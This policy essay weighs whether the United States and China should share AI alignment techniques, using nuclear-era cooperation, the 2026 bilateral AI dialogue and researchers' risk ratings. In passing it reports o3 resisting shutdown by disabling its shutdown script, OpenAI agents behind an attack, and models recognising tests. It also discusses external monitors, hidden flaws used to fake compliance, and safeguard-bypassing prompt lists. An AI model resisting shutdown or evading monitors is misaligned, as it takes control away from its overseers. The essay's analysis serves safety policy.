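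1. The United States and China want different world orders, and each is developing AI partly to shape the one it wants.
2. American law would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not.
3. China is behind in models and chips, so rules that slow everyone down help it catch up.
4. Inspectors could not check compliance. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and fraudulent emails at noon, and nothing an inspector could count would change.

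They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, and developing AI as fast as possible.

The second, third and fourth points are serious objections to a treaty that caps what AI companies may build. They are much weaker objections to sharing an alignment technique, because such a technique does not slow anyone down, and a Chinese company that accepted one but never used it would mainly harm itself. Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping its treaties. The Senate knew about that record in 1991 but still voted for Nunn–Lugar, largely because the programme paid for things Americans could see, such as a demolished silo.

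The strongest argument against sharing comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Some of the technology and trained people that spread this way ended up in weapons programmes. Sharing alignment techniques could have a similar effect, because they make a system do what its developers intend, whatever that is. A Chinese intelligence agency would also prefer a hacking model that follows orders. An American who shares such a technique is betting that an uncontrollable Chinese system is more dangerous than an obedient one. Whether that is true depends on what the people giving the orders want.

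The paper's evidence on loss of control does not fit its conclusion well. Dodge and Hochberg infer from o3's resistance to shutdown that controlling the spread of advanced AI is "incredibly important". But o3 was an American company's model, and keeping it from China would not have made it less likely to resist shutdown. Their advice to go as fast as possible makes sense if the main danger is the rival, but much less sense if it is the developer's own system. The paper came out on 13 July 2026, just before the news about OpenAI's agents, so it could not have taken those incidents into account. According to a note at the end, Claude wrote most of the part containing the shutdown results and the points about inspection and Atoms for Peace, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. Claude's role is a reason to check the facts in that part, but it does not affect the quality of the arguments.

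### The case for cooperation

Advocates of cooperation mostly appeal to the shared threat. An essay published on the eve of the Beijing summit, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), points out that new American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Criminals could use such a model to attack banks in either country, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) says the summit's agreement to hold talks was significant and got too little attention.

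Chinese experts make similar arguments. *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), an introduction to a discussion of the talks from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says that AI is creating risks that neither country can manage alone. It also admits that the two lack trust, and suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce the risk. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Another survey of reactions is titled *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It's not surprising that state universities welcome the Chinese president's initiative, but Tsinghua's remark about the lack of trust goes further than the official statements.

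The nuclear record suggests that a shared threat is necessary but not enough, since Washington worried about Pakistan's weapons but still did not share its locks. If Ding is right, specialists from the two countries have to work together first. Tsinghua's centre has worked with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That is a useful start, but the participants are mostly policy experts, and the trust that mattered in Russia was between people who had built experiments together.

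### Why thieves are an easier common enemy

American and Chinese officials often describe the danger they share as misuse of AI by third parties. After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs.

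There are good reasons to start with keeping powerful models from criminal gangs. Neither government has to admit that its own companies made a mistake, and neither loses an advantage when a gang fails to get a model. Cooperating on loss of control would require each country to discuss failures inside its most valuable companies, and Russian weapons scientists would not answer that kind of question in 1992.

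Nuclear history supports this. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz summarizes, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The United States and Russia also kept removing uranium from Kazakhstan and Poland after they stopped working together inside Russia.

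Keeping powerful AI from terrorists may be the easier goal to agree on but the harder one to achieve. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and some American ones have published the weights of strong models for anyone to download, and a protocol cannot keep a model from a criminal who already has a copy. Beijing and Washington could therefore agree on this goal quickly, then find that acting on it would mean stopping their own companies from publishing weights.

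No constituency favours losing control of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. American officials say much the same. This general goal is easy to agree on, but agreeing to it commits neither government to any particular test or technique.

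### Where the official talks stand

The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and then had no direct contact on AI safety for two years. The main events since then are these:

- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump visits Beijing, and the two presidents agree to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026:** the first round takes place during trade talks in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirms in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead it.
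- **23–25 September:** during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two countries agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Bessent says afterwards that they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.
- **20 November:** Trump announces that he and Xi will set up "joint guardrails" on AI.
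- **27 November:** the date the two sides set for the second round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.
- **30 November:** American departments warn US companies of growing risks in China, and the next day Beijing accuses Washington of smearing it.

Neither government appears to have published an account of the second round by the start of December. They had not settled on a common name for the talks. The American text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue".

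Bessent described the most concrete plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official agenda may already include some alignment techniques, since these include methods for testing whether a model does what its developers intend. But he did not say which tests he meant, and developers also test models for other things, such as hacking ability.

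The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails either. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the announcement was a change of position, if he keeps to it.

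The incident channel is the most promising part, because it needs little trust and would be useful even if the two countries agreed on nothing else. Its value depends on what companies tell their governments, and how quickly. OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents were behind an attack, so a government that relied on the company could not have warned Beijing before then.

Trade officials run the dialogue, which gives it a regular place on the calendar and two leaders with direct access to their presidents. This could also be a weakness, because it ties the talks to disputes over tariffs, minerals and chips, and the US–Chinese trade truce faces a deadline in January 2027. After 2014, Washington and Moscow each withheld the nuclear cooperation the other wanted, and most of their remaining cooperation ended within a year. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit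 in Miami, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

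## Choosing which alignment techniques to share, and how

If Washington and Beijing do exchange good practices for testing AI models, as Bessent expects, someone will have to decide which practices to hand over, and the same decision will come up for every alignment technique that follows. Nuclear history offers no ready-made rule, but it does suggest a procedure:

1. Ask how much tacit knowledge the technique needs, and how much anyone explaining it would have to reveal about the developer's own system.
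2. Check it for four risks. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm.
3. Choose the channel that passes on the technique and as little else as possible.

The first step is based on Ding's cases, in which rivals could share simple safety technology as an idea, while sharing complex technology required people who already trusted each other. The four risks come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at universities and AI policy institutes.

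### What a technique needs and what it reveals

A technique that needs little know-how can still reveal a lot. Anyone can use a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but the list exposes weaknesses in the donor's model. By contrast, judging whether a test scenario is realistic takes experience, but an expert could teach it without mentioning any particular model.

Before talking to a rival, an AI developer can test whether a method depends on tacit knowledge. It can give its written description of the method to a competent team that has never spoken to the inventors. If the team gets the same result, the document is enough and nobody needs to visit the rival to explain it. If the team fails, the method probably depends on something the developer has not written down.

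### How researchers rate the risks

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research already proposed for cooperation: verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system), protocols (written standards and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave).

| | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
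|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, though they do not tell governments to avoid the other two areas. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they cover risks but not benefits. They also apply to whole areas, although techniques within an area can differ in risk. A test for biased answers and a test for knowledge of pathogens are both evaluations, but only the pathogen test needs an expert with knowledge that governments want to keep secret.

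The larger gap is that the table omits training methods and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Both are close to the centre of alignment research, and anyone who wants to share them has to ask the four questions from scratch.

### Weighing safety against capability

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) offers a rule of thumb for techniques that make a model both safer and more capable. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Comparing the two effects is the right approach, but nobody can measure either to within a few percent, so the rule will only settle cases where one effect is much larger than the other.

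People often respond to worries about capability by saying that Chinese researchers are good enough to find most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

If Chinese developers would soon find a technique on their own, the decision whether to share it matters less, but the right choice stays the same. Sharing a technique six months before they would have found it gives them six months of extra safety and six months of extra capability. If they would have found it in one month, they get one month of each. Faster independent discovery does count against forms of sharing that do a fixed amount of harm, such as a visit that exposes other secrets, because the benefit shrinks while the harm stays the same.

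### Four channels

- **Open publication** passes on whatever fits in a document. American and Soviet weapons scientists learned about each other's work on shock waves this way. The donor cannot choose who reads it.
- **Negative guidance** tells a partner that its plan will not work, without saying what would.
- **Joint tests on models behind the frontier** let both sides practise a method on a system that neither needs to protect, much as Arzamas-16 built a model warehouse before anyone installed the equipment around real plutonium.
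- **Staff working side by side** can pass on tacit knowledge. They also learn things that have nothing to do with the project.

Negative guidance works differently in AI. A Russian engineer who heard that his design would fail saved some months of work. A Chinese developer who hears the same about a training method may save the computing power needed for a large training run, which American export controls try to limit. Warning a developer about a training method therefore gives away more than it seems to. Warning about a flaw in a test, such as that models can tell when someone is running it, gives away much less.

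### Four techniques, worked through

| Technique | Know-how needed | Main risk | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test protocol | Little | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Publication, with private test questions |
| Training from human feedback | Little for the basic method, much for the refinements | Capability gain | None for the refinements, except warnings about failures |
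| Interpretability tool | Moderate to high | Handing over model weights | Joint tests on a published model |
| Verification research | High | Hidden flaws in the shared instrument | Staff side by side, with open designs |

One published protocol tests whether a model resists being switched off. It specifies how to set up the task, when to announce the shutdown and how to count the failures. Because the protocol is already public, explaining it to Chinese researchers adds almost no risk.

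The same kind of document becomes riskier when the test measures a dangerous ability. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can also be used to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers now build into some models. RAND adds that a company could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

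Sheehan thinks tests for dangerous abilities would be among the most valuable things to exchange, and calls such talks "delicate but doable". His two examples are the ability to discover new pathogens and to evade a human operator's control. I would treat them separately, because a test for evading control needs no secret biology and bears directly on the danger the two countries share.

The two countries should share their testing methods but not their test questions. If a company trains its model on the questions, the score goes up without the model getting any better. Each country could write its own questions to the same protocol and compare results. Chinese testers would also help check how models behave in Chinese, which Americans do badly alone.

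**Training from human feedback.** This method has three stages.

1. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and if the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.
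3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

None of these stages is specific to safety, so the method can train a model to be honest, useful or loyal to a party, depending on what the raters prefer. It also made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with more than a hundred times as many weights. Bucknall and colleagues use the method as their example of safety work that also improves performance, and RAND calls it directly dual-use.

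Chinese companies already use the basic method of training models on human ratings, so American companies no longer need to decide whether to share it. Companies still keep private how they instruct the raters, which examples they choose, and how they stop a model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring. These refinements need a lot of tacit knowledge, and most of them would make a Chinese product better as well as safer. I think an American company should keep them private, but it could warn others about failures it has seen.

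The four risks also leave out harm to the rival's own citizens. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) maps alignment methods to the ways governments and companies could use them to control information, and presents evidence that this has already begun. According to Sheehan, China's early AI rules were mainly about keeping control of information online. Withholding a method that Beijing already has would not protect Chinese readers, but helping to refine it would make the helper partly responsible for the resulting censorship.

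Some interpretability tools read the numbers inside a model as it works and try to identify what they represent, which requires access to the model's weights. Such a tool might one day show that a model that answers politely is planning something else. But if American researchers demonstrated it on their company's best model and let their guests run it themselves, the guests could leave with a copy of the model, which is worth far more than the tool.

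A team can share an alignment tool without sharing its own model. Both teams could practise on a model whose weights are already public, then apply the tool to their own systems in private. The donor would have to trust the recipient's account of the results, as the Americans did when Russia wrote its own container-monitoring software. A tool that works on an older model may also fail on a newer one.

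RAND warns that discoveries about how models work inside have, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which help most where chips are scarce. That is a reason to review each finding before sharing it. But a few cases are a weak reason to withhold all research of this kind, especially since much of it is already published.

**Joint research on verification.** A verifier checks whether a company's claim is true, for example that it trained a model on a particular dataset. An evaluator might instead ask what data the company used. Because the verifier only checks what the company has already said, the work seldom makes anyone's models better.

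This research needs side-by-side work more than the other three examples do, because each country has to trust the instrument even when the result is unwelcome. A partner could also use the research to build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders who find faults in it.

Inspectors might also learn things unrelated to the inspection, such as how a data centre guards its computers. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, addressed a similar problem by fixing the resolution of the sensors in advance. The host country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the idea of a "new START for AI", which would use custom hardware and cryptographic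 proofs to verify claims without revealing the data behind them.

A more basic limit is that verification can confirm how a company trained a model, or how much computing power it used, but not what the model has learned to aim for. Mathematical proofs can show that some software will behave as specified, but Bucknall and colleagues call these methods severely underdeveloped for language models.

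### A permissive action link for AI

People who want to share alignment techniques favour the coded lock as a precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it to argue that everyone has an incentive to spread solutions to the alignment problem, and RAND opens with the same case. A natural conclusion is that someone should build a "permissive action link for AI" and give it away.

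A lock on a bomb controls who can use it, and once the right person enters the code, the bomb does what its owner expects. The closest equivalent for AI is a system that keeps thieves from running a stolen model, such as hardware that unlocks the weights only for an approved user. Bucknall and colleagues include shared standards for protecting weights among the protocols that suit rivals. They compare them to international encryption standards, which countries develop together while maintaining their own secure versions. Kennedy's officials took a similar approach when they described the lock to Moscow and left the Soviets to build their own.

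But such a lock would not prevent loss of control, because an approved user's model may misbehave. The equivalent safeguard for that would be an off switch. Unlike a bomb, an AI model might try to disable the switch, as o3 did with its shutdown script, so the switch has to be outside the model, in software that monitors the model's actions and can cut off its tools or computing power.

Systems for monitoring AI models are promising to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly testing these systems avoids some of the risks of jointly testing the models themselves, such as advancing a rival's capabilities. Each country could build its own monitor from a common design, so neither would have to accept a foreign-built one that might contain a hidden function.

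The comparison still has two problems. Washington had a working lock when it told Moscow about the idea, whereas nobody yet has a monitor that would reliably stop a system more capable than today's. Safety techniques can also encourage riskier behavior. According to RAND, American officials withheld locks from Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese or American military that trusted its AI more might use it in more places before that trust was justified.

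### Talking about rules, or building a laboratory together

RAND's 2025 commentary concludes that the "safer bet may be" to avoid technical subjects. It suggests discussing risk-management frameworks, red lines that would mark a model as dangerous, incident reporting, and how to run a government safety institute. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some of it.

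This is sensible advice for a first meeting, but the history that RAND cites does not support it well. Prior engagement between experts helped in the nuclear case because physicists had done physics together. Officials who compare reporting rules get to know each other, but they do not learn how good the other country's engineers are or build the kind of trust that came from testing a generator together at Arzamas-16. Technical subjects are not always dangerous to share, either. Verification research is highly technical, and Bucknall and colleagues rate it among the safest areas. RAND also admits that some non-technical subjects could help China develop AI faster.

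*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) goes to the other extreme. It proposes merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory and split the computing power for running its models roughly equally. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.

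The argument for a joint laboratory starts from the fact that a model costs nothing to copy. If the leader shares its model, the follower catches up at once, leaving no race to win. But a promise to share would not be believable, since either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. On this argument, a joint laboratory solves the problem as long as it remains the best in the world.

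I doubt that it does, because free copying also helps a country that cheats. A secret national laboratory could start with everything the joint one knew and add its own work, so it would never have to fall behind. Having two versions is also a problem, because most training from human feedback happens when a base model is adapted. The countries would share the work that makes AI powerful and do much of the alignment separately.

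Large joint projects also tend to be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is nine years late and that private companies may overtake it. A slow fusion project is still useful, but OpenSeek would lose its purpose as soon as someone overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib reject the procedure's assumption that a rival's capability gain is a loss. If they are right about the danger of a race, a shared lead is better than a contested one. But the United States is restricting China's access to chips, and is very unlikely to give it half of a common supply.

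Most other proposals fall between these two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues for joint safety research, which might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and suggests starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists shared AI research among the possible results of the September talks. Brookings proposes that the two sides compare methods for reducing risk, including alignment and ways to contain a model in a safe environment.

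Brookings borrows from Sheehan the idea of "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts because it wants to and neither asks for anything in return. Sheehan would turn down an offer from Chinese officials to do safety work in exchange for chips. This approach avoids the problem of 2014, when Washington and Moscow each withheld what it saw as a favour, but neither country can press the other to do more than it already wants to. Sheehan accepts that this may not be enough.

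### Where the procedure strains

Under Nunn–Lugar, the United States could stop delivering fences, and it had a right to check how Russia used what it had received. But the recipient of an alignment technique can copy it for any purpose, including a military one, and the donor will probably never find out. The donor therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before sharing. Sharing techniques is much cheaper than Nunn–Lugar, which needed $400 million a year from Congress.

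Much alignment work is also already public. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions alignment techniques among the countermeasures that American and Chinese experts already recognize. A column in Jewish World Review, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers have no foreign authors. Under the procedure, researchers would mostly handle published work as they do now.

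The hard decisions are about techniques that companies have not published, and companies are badly placed to make them. A firm that keeps a training method secret is usually hiding it from American competitors as much as from Chinese ones. If it publishes the method for safety reasons, it bears the whole loss while everyone else benefits. Los Alamos never had this problem because the government owned its secrets. Washington could pay a company to release a method or ask it to share one privately, but it has no one to ask like Hecker, who could both judge the science and speak for the institution that owned it.

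The most serious problem is that nobody can yet certify that an alignment technique works. A guard can test a radiation detector at a door by carrying a small radioactive source past it, but testing a model only shows how it behaved in the test.

1. A model goes through 1,000 trials without misbehaving.
2. By the usual 95 percent standard, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent.
3. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate just under that would still mean nearly 3,000 failures a day.

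This also assumes favourable conditions, in which the trials resemble real use and the model does not recognize them as trials. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that training from human feedback sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and that proving to another country what an AI system will do still involves unsolved technical problems. Sheehan writes that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

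A donor could therefore give a rival a technique that seems to work, and the rival could release a more dangerous model because of it. To reduce this risk, the donor should share its evidence along with the method, including the cases where the method failed. Companies dislike publishing failures, but a list of them is probably the safest and most useful thing an American laboratory could send to a Chinese one, because it helps the recipient avoid false confidence and most failures reveal little that would make a model more capable.

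### If AI systems do the alignment research

All of this assumes that the know-how is in people's heads. Developers already use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and they hope to have them do much of alignment research too. That shift would change the first step of the procedure in two opposite ways.

An AI agent works from written instructions and leaves records of what it tried. Know-how that once took months of working beside colleagues to learn would increasingly be in files, which are easy to send and steal. A capable agent in Beijing could work out from a short description what a human team would have needed a visit to learn. Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology would matter less, and fewer techniques would need staff to work together in person. The two countries would also lose some of the contact that built trust in the Russian case.

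The skill may instead end up inside the model that does the research. If a technique works only because a particular American model is good at applying it, then sharing the technique means sharing access to that model, which its owner would be very unlikely to give a rival. The recipient would also have to trust alignment work by a system whose own alignment nobody can certify. It would have the same reason to worry about hidden functions as Pakistan had with American locks, but here even the American company might not know about them.

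I expect the first effect to matter more for methods that researchers can check, and the second for methods they cannot. Checking would then be the scarce skill, and people from both countries could learn it together. One team would hide a fault in a published model, and the other would see whether its tools could find it.
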